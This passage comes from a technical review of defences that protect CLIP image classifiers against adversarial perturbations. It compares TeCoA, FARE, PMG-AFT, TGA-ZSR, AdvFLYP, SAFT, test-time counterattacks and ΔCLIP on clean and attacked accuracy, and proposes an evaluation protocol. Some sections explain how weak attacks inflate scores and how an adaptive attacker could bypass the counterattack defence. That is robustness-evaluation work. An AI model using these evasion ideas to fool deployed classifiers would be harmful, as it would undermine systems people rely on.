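| Aircraft | Base, Dyslexify | 1,212 and 1,154 | 58 | 2,366 | 0.24 |
| Food-101 | Base, Defense-Prefix | 22,846 and 22,682 | 164 | 4,972 | 0.02 |
| Food-101 | Base, Dyslexify | 22,846 and 22,551 | 295 | 5,103 | below 0.001 |
| ImageNet-100 | Base, Defense-Prefix | 3,988 and 4,085 | 97 | 1,927 | 0.03 |
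| RTA-100 | Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify | 622 and 710 | 88 | 668 | below 0.001 |
| Disentangling | Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify | 149 and 109 | 40 | 102 | below 0.001 |
| PAINT photographs | Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify | 79 and 84 | 5 | 57 | 0.60 |

Both of Defense-Prefix's losses are statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the one on Food-101 is only 0.65 points. With a large test set, a loss can be significant but too small to matter to most users. Dyslexify's loss on Aircraft is significant only if Dyslexify and the base model disagree on fewer than about 850 pictures. That seems likely, since Dyslexify leaves nine tenths of the attention heads unchanged, but the published scores can't confirm it.

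The PAINT result can't pass a significance test even in the case most favourable to Dyslexify, where the two defences disagree on exactly five photographs and Dyslexify is right on all of them. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. If Dyslexify alone were right on 15 photographs and Defense-Prefix alone on 10, the p-value would be 0.42. If the defences disagree on 15% of photographs, a test would need nearly 600 photographs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 4.5 points.

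On RTA-100 and Disentangling, the differences are too large to be explained by chance, but they are in opposite directions. Azuma and Matsui report that the Disentangling photographs show only 19 kinds of object. A model that fails on one kind of object probably fails on most photographs of it, so the results for individual photographs aren't independent and the test understates the uncertainty.

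### Luck in training

Defense-Prefix's gain on ImageNet-100 also passes McNemar's test, yet the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues reran the method. The two findings are compatible because the test compares two finished models and can't show what a second training run would produce.

Repeated runs can measure this variation. The text-guided attention paper gives standard deviations over several runs of its defence, TGA-ZSR. The standard deviation was 0.08 points for average clean accuracy over 16 datasets, but 1.03 points for Stanford Cars alone. With that spread, two runs of the same training method would differ by more than 2 points on Stanford Cars about one time in six. A 2-point loss on one dataset in a single run is therefore weak evidence against a training method.

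Testing on many datasets also makes a false result more likely. If a defence changes nothing, independent tests at the 5% level on 14 datasets have a 51% chance of finding at least one false gain or loss. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Hufe and colleagues used two datasets besides ImageNet-100, so the threshold becomes 2.5%, and both of Defense-Prefix's losses are still significant at that level.

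### What an average can hide

In Azuma and Matsui's original tests, Defense-Prefix lowered average clean accuracy over ten datasets by 0.64 points. The losses on textures (3.93 points) and flowers (2.50) account for all of it. The changes on the other eight datasets add up to a gain of 0.04 points.

If we treat the ten datasets as a sample of possible datasets, the 95% interval for the average change runs from −1.7 to +0.5 points, so there may be no general loss. But the loss on textures is almost certainly real for that trained vector. The texture dataset has 1,880 test pictures, and Defense-Prefix got 74 fewer right than CLIP. That difference is significant at the 5% level unless the two models' answers differ on nearly 1,400 of the pictures.

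An average can also understate the loss on other datasets if it includes the one used for tuning. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* reports results for TGA-ZSR trained on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. Its clean accuracy rose by 8.6 points on ImageNet but fell by 38.4 on Food-101 and by 32.9 on Stanford Cars. The average fell by 13.0 points over all 16 datasets and by 14.5 without ImageNet.

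The choice of datasets affects rankings too. In the same experiments, the paper's own defence, TRAG, had an average clean accuracy 2.5 points higher than FARE's. Leaving out ImageNet reduces the lead to 1.7 points, and leaving out ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch as well reduces it to 1.2. FARE was more accurate on food, cars, flowers and aircraft, so someone who wants to classify those would choose it despite its lower average.

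Scores near chance also distort averages, as those on PCAM did in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. In the TGA-ZSR paper, TeCoA averaged 28.1% and FARE 18.3% under projected gradient descent (PGD). Nearly a third of that lead comes from PCAM (47.4% against 10.2%) and EuroSAT (12.1% against 0.1%), where TeCoA's scores were close to chance.

### Prompts and borrowed baselines

Prompts and class names affect accuracy even when the model stays the same. On EuroSAT, Azuma and Matsui used "a centered satellite photo of a" before the class name and measured 42.98% accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. Xing and colleagues used "This is a photo of a" and measured 38.32%.

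The gap is even larger on Stanford Cars, where the figures are 58.72% and 52.13%, although the two prompts are almost identical there. The car names might have been spelled differently or the images prepared differently, but neither paper examines this.

Such gaps matter when someone takes the base accuracy from one paper and the defended accuracy from another. FARE scored 48.68% on cars in Xing and colleagues' tests, 3.5 points below their own base model. The loss would look like 10.0 points if that score were compared with Azuma and Matsui's base figure.

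### Choosing settings on one dataset

Researchers usually try several settings and keep the one that scores best. Suppose five settings are equally good and chance moves each score independently by about 0.8 points. On average, the best score will be about 0.9 points too high. The chosen setting has no such advantage on another dataset, so selection alone can produce a gain on the tuning data that doesn't appear elsewhere.

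Selection can also change the model itself by determining when training stops. Xing and colleagues checked accuracy under attack on Tiny-ImageNet after every pass over the training data, and stopped when it hadn't improved for ten passes. Tiny-ImageNet's pictures and classes come from ImageNet, which they used to train TeCoA, FARE and the other defences in their comparison. Because the stopping rule uses only this measure, training can continue while it improves, even if clean accuracy or accuracy on food or satellite pictures is falling.

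The paper's own defence was trained on web pictures, so Tiny-ImageNet was an outside dataset for that model. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, though it isn't obvious which side benefits. A fairer rule would use a dataset unrelated to any of the training data and leave it out of the results.

### A defence that beat two attacks and failed a third

TGA-ZSR adds two penalties to a loss like TeCoA's. Both use maps that show how closely each region of a picture matches the text for its correct class. One penalty keeps the tuned model's map for an attacked picture close to original CLIP's map for the clean picture. The other, weighted by β, keeps the tuned model's map for the clean picture close to that same CLIP map.

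Xing and colleagues retrained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet using its released code. They tested it with PGD, CW (a gradient-based attack named after Carlini and Wagner) and AutoAttack, each with a budget of 1/255. The table shows averages over 14 datasets. PMG-AFT, by Wang and colleagues, penalises departures from the original CLIP's class probabilities.

| Model | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
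| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 23.35 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 33.04 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 34.87 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 |

TGA-ZSR has the best average under PGD and CW, but under AutoAttack it is no better than undefended CLIP. On STL-10, its accuracy drops from 78.89% under PGD to 0.11% under AutoAttack. The other three defences lose between 1 and 2 points when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack.

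Xing and colleagues also averaged the results across the three attacks, which gives TGA-ZSR 25.4% and FARE 22.1%. That ranking is misleading because an attacker can choose the attack that works, so the relevant figure for TGA-ZSR is 0.07%.

### How a defence can obstruct an attack

PGD follows the local slope of the model's error. If that slope points the wrong way, it can miss an effective perturbation within the limit.

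Suppose an attacker can shift a picture along one line, from −1 to +1. At 0, the correct class leads by 0.10. Towards +1, the lead shrinks steadily to 0.06. Towards −1, it first grows to 0.12, then drops sharply, and at −1 the wrong class is ahead. PGD starts at 0, moves in the direction that shrinks the lead, and stops at +1, where the model is still correct. The test counts the picture as safe, although the shift to −1 would fool the model. Training can produce this pattern unintentionally, because it favours whatever makes the training attack fail.

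*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes AutoAttack as several variants of PGD plus the Square attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. *ATAC* (2025) uses a "plus" version with six attacks, some of which aim for a particular wrong class. According to *ZeroGrad* (2021), many earlier defences scored much lower under AutoAttack than under the usual attacks.

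Adding steps to PGD doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger. The TGA-ZSR paper used 100 steps, but each step was 1/255, as large as the largest change allowed, so the search keeps jumping across the permitted range and can't make finer adjustments. Xing and colleagues do not report which part of AutoAttack broke the defence, so exactly what held PGD back is unknown.

### The published AutoAttack result

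The TGA-ZSR paper gives a very different figure for AutoAttack, an average of 30.86% over 16 datasets after tuning on Tiny-ImageNet. Its average under PGD was 42.09%, but that was for a different model. The researchers set β to 0.05 for the main experiments and lowered it to 0.009 for AutoAttack. They don't report results under both attacks for either model.

Their other experiments help fill the gap. The table shows average accuracy under attack at each value of β. The figure for 0.05 comes from a single run.

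| β | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PGD | 31.71 |
| 0.009 | AutoAttack | 30.86 |
| 0.03 | PGD | 31.58 |
| 0.04 | PGD | 37.28 |
| 0.05 | PGD | 41.96 |
| 0.06 | PGD | 40.16 |

At weights up to 0.03, accuracy under PGD stays close to the AutoAttack figure, so the protection there is probably real. The additional ten points appear only at higher weights, where nobody has published an AutoAttack result for the Tiny-ImageNet model. Xing and colleagues' 0.07% suggests that those points come from obstructing PGD, if the released code uses a similar weight.

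The way the researchers chose β may have contributed. They held out a fifth of the Tiny-ImageNet training pictures for this purpose, but measured robustness with only one type of attack. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.05 increased accuracy under attack on the held-out pictures from 47.3% to 64.0%, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Choosing β for the highest score under one attack can produce a model that resists only that attack.

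TGA-ZSR's published lead over PMG-AFT shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.1 under AutoAttack, and the TGA-ZSR paper describes this improvement as limited. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) takes its baseline scores from that paper.

### Signs of a weak attack

Readers can often spot a faulty attack without rerunning it. Accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy on the same pictures, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), however, reports that TeCoA scores 17.2% on clean pictures of scenes and 17.8% under PGD. On pictures of general objects, TeCoA loses only 1.4 points, while in Xing and colleagues' tests with the same budget it lost more than 17 points on average. Perturbations computed for a different model would explain both results.

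*ATAC*, which corrects a model's answers at test time, reports accuracy under AutoAttack that matches or exceeds the clean baseline. A result like that should also be tested against an attacker who knows about the correction and plans for it.

Undefended CLIP provides another check, since a strong attack should bring its accuracy close to zero. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that it still scores 16.2% on STL-10 and 11.7% on Caltech-101 under AutoAttack. Xing and colleagues measured 0.0% and 0.4% on the same datasets. The first paper's attack was probably weaker, so its averages of about 37% to 44% for defended models are likely too high.

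A stronger attack shouldn't give a higher score. The TGA-ZSR paper reports 18.3% for FARE under PGD but 19.8% under AutoAttack. Either AutoAttack missed perturbations that PGD found, or the two tests differed in some other way.

### A reporting protocol

These checks would make it much easier to judge whether a defence really loses accuracy on other datasets:

1. List clean and attacked accuracy for every dataset, next to the scores of the original model. Use the same prompts and pictures for both models, and give the number of test pictures and the accuracy of random guessing.
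2. Report the tuning dataset, and any dataset drawn from it, separately from the average. Choose settings and stopping points on data that don't count towards the results.
3. Include a control model fine-tuned on the same pictures without perturbations, with the same learning rate and number of passes.
4. Compute attacks against the finished, defended model. Include gradient attacks with small steps and at least one attack that needs no gradients, and count a picture as correct only if the model survives all of them. Then raise the budget until accuracy approaches zero. If it never does, the attack is probably failing.
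5. Train the defence at least three times with different random seeds, and give the spread for each dataset as well as for the average.
6. Publish each model's answer for every picture, or at least the counts b and c. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then (c − b)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n, where b counts the pictures that only the base model gets right. If Defense-Prefix and the base model disagreed on 600 Aircraft pictures, for example, the loss of 3.4 points would have an interval from 2.0 to 4.9 points.

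## Which methods reduce the losses, and at what price?

A defence like TeCoA loses clean accuracy on other datasets partly because it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset and partly because of the perturbations. Broader tuning data can largely prevent the loss from narrow tuning. The loss from the perturbations is harder to avoid, and the methods with the smallest losses either need far more computation or owe their results to tests in which the attacker didn't know about the defence.

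### Staying close to the original model

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP beside the model in training. For a clean picture x and its perturbed version z, the loss is

L = L_TeCoA + KL(p_tuned(z) ‖ p_original(z)) + KL(p_tuned(z) ‖ p_tuned(x))

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) log [p(k) / q(k)]. This is the same measure of disagreement between two sets of class probabilities as in Defense-Prefix's identity loss.

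Suppose the original CLIP assigns a perturbed picture of a dog probabilities of 80% for "dog", 15% for "wolf" and 5% for "mouse". TeCoA's loss alone would push "dog" towards 100%. With the first penalty added, the loss is lowest at about 92% for "dog", 6% for "wolf" and 2% for "mouse". The model becomes more confident, but "wolf" is still three times as likely as "mouse". The perturbation targets the model being trained, so the original CLIP may still recognise the picture and give useful probabilities.

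In Wang and colleagues' experiment on Tiny-ImageNet, the first of the two penalties accounted for the large gain in clean accuracy but raised average accuracy under attack only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the second raised that average to 32.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the tuning dataset, PMG-AFT did worse than TeCoA, with 14.8% versus 19.3% under attack and 46.9% versus 48.8% on clean pictures. One would expect a method that stays closer to the original model to fit the tuning data less well. But the scores appear to come from only 512 test pictures, so the difference under attack is about 23 pictures.

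Zhang et al. and Xing et al. later retrained both methods to compare them with their own. The table gives average accuracy, with PGD attacks of up to 1/255. Wang et al. include Tiny-ImageNet in their averages, while the others leave out the tuning data.

| Experiment | Tuning data | TeCoA, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | TeCoA, attacked | PMG-AFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 46.99 | 55.71 | 26.96 | 31.95 |
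| Zhang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 43.08 | 37.42 | 26.00 | 27.54 |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 51.35 | 54.25 | 33.77 | 35.85 |

PMG-AFT improved accuracy under attack in every experiment, though by less in the later ones. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 5.7. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate twice as high as Wang and colleagues did, which may have contributed to the loss.

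The ImageNet result is more useful, because much of the loss from tuning on Tiny-ImageNet has little to do with the defence. When tuned on ImageNet, PMG-AFT had higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on all 14 datasets except EuroSAT. Its clean accuracy still averaged 7.8 points below the original CLIP's, and on Food-101 it lost 19 points, compared with 28 for TeCoA.

PMG-AFT's additional computation is modest. Wang and colleagues measured 849 seconds for each pass over Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 551 for TeCoA. Zhang and colleagues measured 660 seconds for PMG-AFT and 801 for TeCoA. Their result is odd, because PMG-AFT does everything TeCoA does and also runs the frozen copy, so the two programs probably differ in other ways.

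### Mixing old and new weights

Another way to stay close to the original model is to fine-tune as usual and then average the weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_original + αθ_tuned

Weight interpolation takes a weighted average of the original and tuned models' weights, with α ranging from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the tuned one). WiSE-FT applies this to ordinary fine-tuning, and PAINT applies it to defences against misleading text. Once the tuned model is finished, the user can try many values of α without further training.

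A simple calculation shows why averaging the original and tuned weights might give a better model than either. Suppose the loss on the tuning data is lowest at the tuned weights, the loss on other data is lowest at the original weights, and each loss rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point.

| α | Share of the gain on the tuning data | Share of the damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
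| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A model halfway between the original and the tuned one would have three quarters of the gain on the tuning data and a quarter of the losses on other benchmarks. The last steps of tuning add little to the gain and cause the largest losses.

These assumptions may not suit defences against perturbations. The original CLIP gets almost nothing right under attack, and an average that includes much of its weights may keep enough of its weak points for the attack to succeed. Accuracy under attack could then stay near zero until α is quite large, and by then most of the losses on other benchmarks would have returned.

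The evidence doesn't settle this. Wang and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, and PMG-AFT beat weight averaging on both. But they plotted only one point for averaging, and a fair comparison would trace the whole curve from α = 0 to α = 1. Azuma and Matsui also tested PAINT with only one value of α, so their results don't show how much the averaging helped.

### Tuning on web pictures with captions

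Xing and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million random image-caption pairs from LAION-400M. In each batch of 256 pairs, the attack perturbs all the images together so that they no longer match their captions. Training then updates only the image encoder to restore the match. Training the text encoder as well lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and accuracy under attack by almost 4.

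Two additional penalties were tested. The first limits changes in the matching probabilities, as PMG-AFT does, but uses the captions in the batch instead of class names. The second limits changes in the direction of the image vector. The table shows averages over 14 datasets, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 |
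| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, probability penalty | 53.86 | 37.40 |
| AdvFLYP, vector penalty | 57.50 | 35.01 |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84 | 37.74 |

All versions protect better than PMG-AFT. Xing and colleagues present the version with both penalties as their main result, but the vector penalty alone gives the highest clean accuracy, 3.3 points above PMG-AFT.

The improvement over TeCoA is especially large on cars, where accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 11.8% to 24.6% with both penalties, and on CIFAR-10, where it rises from 35.4% to 50.2%. The main exception is EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Under PGD, AdvFLYP without penalties scores 5.76% there, compared with 15.37% for TeCoA, and adding both penalties raises it only to 12.88%. Random guessing among ten classes gives about 10%, so even TeCoA offers little useful protection. The drop in accuracy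 on clean EuroSAT images matters more. AdvFLYP lowers it from 38.3% to about 24%, slightly below TeCoA's 27.0%.

AdvFLYP also loses the advantage on ImageNet. The next table compares AdvFLYP with both penalties to PMG-AFT, which was trained on ImageNet, under a PGD attack at 1/255.

| Test | Original CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
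| ImageNet | 59.75 | 61.74 | 52.43 | 39.42 | 31.15 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10 | 59.94 | 60.40 | 40.95 | 42.45 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71 | 12.32 | 13.32 | 3.01 | 4.04 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 39.47 | 36.91 | 37.07 | 25.07 | 25.36 |
| ObjectNet | 33.28 | 21.47 | 22.36 | 9.61 | 10.72 |

Under attack, AdvFLYP scores 8.3 points lower than PMG-AFT on ImageNet and 0.3 to 1.5 points higher on the four variants. Xing and colleagues average only the variants, which puts AdvFLYP ahead, 20.6% to 19.7%. Including ImageNet would put PMG-AFT ahead, 23.6% to 22.7%. PMG-AFT is therefore the better choice for pictures that resemble ImageNet's.

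Both methods have nearly the same losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, although AdvFLYP never trained on ImageNet, so overfitting to ImageNet can't be the main reason. Training on perturbed pictures seems to make a model worse at unusual photographs, whatever the dataset.

### Is it the pictures or the captions?

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its pictures, its texts and its loss. Xing and colleagues ran further experiments that help to separate these.

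Replacing TeCoA's classification loss with CLIP's matching loss brought no benefit on its own. With ImageNet pictures and ordinary class prompts, the change lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.2% to 31.2% and barely affected clean accuracy.

Xing and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that describes pictures, to caption every ImageNet picture. A model tuned on these captions with both penalties averaged 36.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 33.9% for PMG-AFT and 37.7% for AdvFLYP tuned on web pictures. Captioning the same ImageNet pictures thus accounts for about 3.0 of the 3.9 points between PMG-AFT and AdvFLYP. Most of the improvement in protection therefore doesn't require web data, although Xing and colleagues emphasise the additional gain from it. The captioned model also kept 34.3% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 29.5% for AdvFLYP, which makes it a reasonable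 compromise for someone who wants protection on both ImageNet and other benchmarks.

Web pictures have a clearer advantage in clean accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP without any perturbations on 100,000 pictures from each source:

| Test | Original CLIP | Tuned on web pairs | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75 | 59.69 | 67.19 |
| Food-101 | 83.83 | 83.06 | 77.99 |
| Stanford Cars | 52.13 | 52.94 | 46.61 |
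| EuroSAT | 38.32 | 34.58 | 35.83 |
| Average of 14 datasets, without ImageNet | 62.03 | 62.14 | 60.46 |

Ordinary tuning on web pairs causes no loss on average, but AdvFLYP without penalties loses 7.8 points, so nearly all of its loss must come from the perturbations. The comparison is rough because AdvFLYP used ten times as many pairs and a higher learning rate, but it explains why better data helps only up to a point.

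AdvFLYP needs about as many pictures as ImageNet contains, and its training used a single A100 graphics processor. Accuracy on both clean and attacked images rose steadily with more image-text pairs. Batches smaller than 256 worked poorly, while larger ones improved clean accuracy but weakened the protection.

### Adversarial training from the start

*Double Visual Defense* trains the image encoder of a new model, ΔCLIP, on perturbed pictures from the start instead of fine-tuning an existing CLIP. It uses DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web pictures, with a mix of original and model-written captions. Training starts with small pictures and two-step attacks, then moves to larger pictures and up to four steps.

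The table compares ΔCLIP with two undefended models and with FARE, trained with a budget of 4/255. The attack uses the same budget. The average covers nine datasets that don't come from ImageNet, including the four listed above it.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP, clean | OpenCLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
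| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 59.9 | 63.3 | 9.7 | 42.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 77.9 | 89.6 | 91.7 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| Aircraft | 31.6 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Average of nine | 72.7 | 73.4 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP matches the undefended models' average clean accuracy and gives more than twice as much protection as FARE. Under attack on cars, it keeps 96% of its clean accuracy, while fine-tuned models lose most of theirs. With ΔCLIP, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures was 42.7%, up 5.7 points from the original encoder.

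However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early adversarial training. ΔCLIP also uses a larger encoder than the other models (ViT-H instead of ViT-L), higher-resolution images, different data and an additional captioning loss. Its gain of 13.8 points in clean accuracy over OpenAI's CLIP on cars probably comes mostly from the data, since OpenCLIP gains 11.7 points with no defence. Measuring the accuracy lost to the defence would require training the same model on the same data without perturbations. ΔCLIP has no such base model, so the gains from size and data could be offsetting a loss of several points.

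EuroSAT is again the exception. ΔCLIP scores about 25 points below both undefended models on clean satellite images, and under attack it scores worse than random guessing. Neither broad data nor early adversarial training prevented this loss.

ΔCLIP also took far more compute to train. It processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, which took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. FARE made two passes over ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, less than a two-thousandth as many. Most users can't realistically repeat ΔCLIP's training, so their choice is whether to adopt the finished model.

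### Counterattacks at test time

Three of the researchers behind AdvFLYP had earlier proposed a defence that requires no training. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that attacked pictures are unusually stable. A little random noise moves their image vectors less than it moves those of clean pictures. They measure this with

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

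where n is the noise. Their explanation is that the attack has already moved the picture along the direction to which the encoder responds most, and random noise rarely points that way.

The defence processes each incoming picture as follows:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 and calculates τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the picture as clean and classifies the noisy version.
3. If τ is lower, it searches for a perturbation of up to 4/255 that moves the image vector as far as possible from its present position. This "counterattack" usually takes two steps and needs no label.
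4. It classifies the picture with a weighted average of the perturbations from all the steps, in which the last step counts most.

On 16 datasets, the defence raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 59.8%. Its results on Food-101 contrast with those of fine-tuning, as clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points and accuracy under attack rose from 0.7% to 57.8%.

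Clean accuracy fell most on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. With random noise alone, it was 59.3%, so nearly all of the loss came from clean images that fell below the threshold and triggered a counterattack. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy rose by 10.7 points. Random noise alone gave the same score, so the gain did not come from counterattacks.

Stronger attacks need longer counterattacks, which reduce clean accuracy more. With five counterattack steps against perturbations of 4/255, average accuracy under attack was 20.6%, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.0%. A user who doesn't know how strong the attacks will be has to choose the number of steps in advance, and Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three.

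These scores assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the counterattack. In the attacks on fine-tuned models, the attacker knows the whole defence, because it consists only of the weights. Someone who knew about the counterattack could include its steps when computing the perturbation. They could also search for perturbations that keep τ above 0.2, so that the defence would add only random noise, which by itself gave 3.9% accuracy under attack. Perturbations found this second way might be weaker, so only a test can show how much protection would remain. The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular defence have broken similar methods on older image models.

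The same measurements may help explain why fine-tuning lowers accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced τ on clean pictures by orders of magnitude. Xing and colleagues believe that this lower sensitivity to pixels is the main source of the protection and also makes the encoder less able to capture detail. That would fit the large losses on cars and aircraft, where classes differ in small features. FARE kept more sensitivity and more clean accuracy than TeCoA and PMG-AFT. But this is a correlation among a few models, and it doesn't establish that restoring sensitivity would restore accuracy.

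Counterattacks help some defences more than others. Adding them raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points for TeCoA and 2.1 points for PMG-AFT. With FARE, it rose by 13.9 points, from 20.0% to 33.9%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The attacker didn't know about the counterattack in these tests.

This defence needs no extra training, but it makes every picture take longer to classify. A picture that passes the check needs two forward passes through the encoder instead of one. A picture that triggers a two-step counterattack needs at least four, plus two backward passes to compute the search directions.

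### Richer class descriptions

SAFT, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, changes the texts used in adversarial fine-tuning. They had found that perturbations computed against "A photo of a …" always weakened the picture's match with that text. But on six animal classes, only 64.8% of these perturbations weakened the match with longer descriptions written by a language model.

SAFT uses a language model to describe what each class looks like, keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's vector space, and computes perturbations that weaken the image's average match with all five. Leaving out less relevant descriptions raised accuracy under attack by 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.8 points. Using more than five didn't reliably help.

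In the paper's formula, averaging the five cosines gives the same score as comparing the image with the average of the five text vectors. For example, if two descriptions have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), their average is (0.8, 0), which removes the difference between them. Each class therefore contributes only one direction to the loss, as in TeCoA, so tuning on few classes still leaves much of the image vector unconstrained.

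This may be why SAFT doesn't prevent the usual losses after tuning on Tiny-ImageNet. It averages about 9 points below the original CLIP's scores in the counterattack experiments, with losses of 25 points on Food-101 and 17 on Stanford Cars. SAFT's own paper compares it with a fine-tuned base model instead.

Tuning on full ImageNet works much better. The version that also gives the language model pictures of each class averaged 63.7% clean accuracy on 15 other datasets, 8.7 points above PMG-AFT, although PMG-AFT was more accurate under attack. The original CLIP averages about 64.4% on those datasets in the counterattack experiments, so the loss appears to be less than one point. However, one of the 15 is Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures come from ImageNet, and a gain there could offset losses on the other datasets in the average.

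SAFT's AutoAttack scores deserve the most weight because SAFT builds on the loss function of TGA-ZSR, which failed against AutoAttack when Xing and colleagues retrained it. After tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT scored 3.9 points higher than TGA-ZSR under PGD but only 1.2 points higher under AutoAttack (30.1% versus 28.9%).

Scores by dataset also help expose mistakes. On the larger ViT-L encoder, SAFT's listed accuracies under attack on STL-10, Oxford Pets and Flowers-102 are identical to its clean ones. The listed scores under attack average 55.7%, but the paper gives 53.5%. The paper's average is probably right, and someone seems to have copied the three clean scores into the wrong row.

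SAFT took 37% longer per pass than TeCoA and needed 2.8 times as much memory (38.8 gigabytes instead of 14.0). The descriptions only have to be generated once, and classification takes no longer than before.

Two other methods from 2026 have published scores for each dataset. TRAG beats FARE in average clean accuracy, but not on every dataset. The method in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* aligns images with a hierarchy of classes, but its tests probably used an attack too weak for a fair comparison with the other methods.

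### How the methods compare

The next table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an undefended CLIP, followed by accuracy under attack. The matched set is ImageNet for PMG-AFT and Tiny-ImageNet for SAFT. The other methods have no labelled matched set, so the table gives their ImageNet results.

| Method | Matched set or ImageNet | Other datasets | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
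| PMG-AFT | +2.0, 37.2% | −7.8, 33.9% | TeCoA's, plus the frozen copy |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | −7.3, 29.5% | −6.2, 37.7% | One A100, a million captioned pictures |
| SAFT | +15.8, 50.4% | −9.3, 30.1% | 2.8 times TeCoA's memory |
| Counterattacks | −10.3, 38.4% | −1.2, 39.2% | No training, slower classification |
| ΔCLIP | −0.7, 60.0% | +0.3, 56.3% | About a week on a large cluster |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the methods were tested differently. The first three were tested against AutoAttack at 1/255, while counterattacks were tested against PGD from an attacker who didn't know about the defence. ΔCLIP was tested against perturbations four times as large, and its changes are measured relative to OpenAI's smaller ViT-L model.

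Xing and colleagues' AdvFLYP experiments allow a direct comparison because all the models used the same encoder, datasets and attacks. On average across the 14 datasets, the original CLIP is the most accurate when fewer than about 11% of the images are attacked. FARE is the most accurate from there to about 12%, AdvFLYP with the vector penalty from about 12% to about 38%, and AdvFLYP with both penalties above that.

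These thresholds vary greatly by dataset. On STL-10, AdvFLYP with both penalties outperforms the original CLIP once 5% of the pictures are attacked. The threshold is 28% on Food-101 and 55% on EuroSAT.
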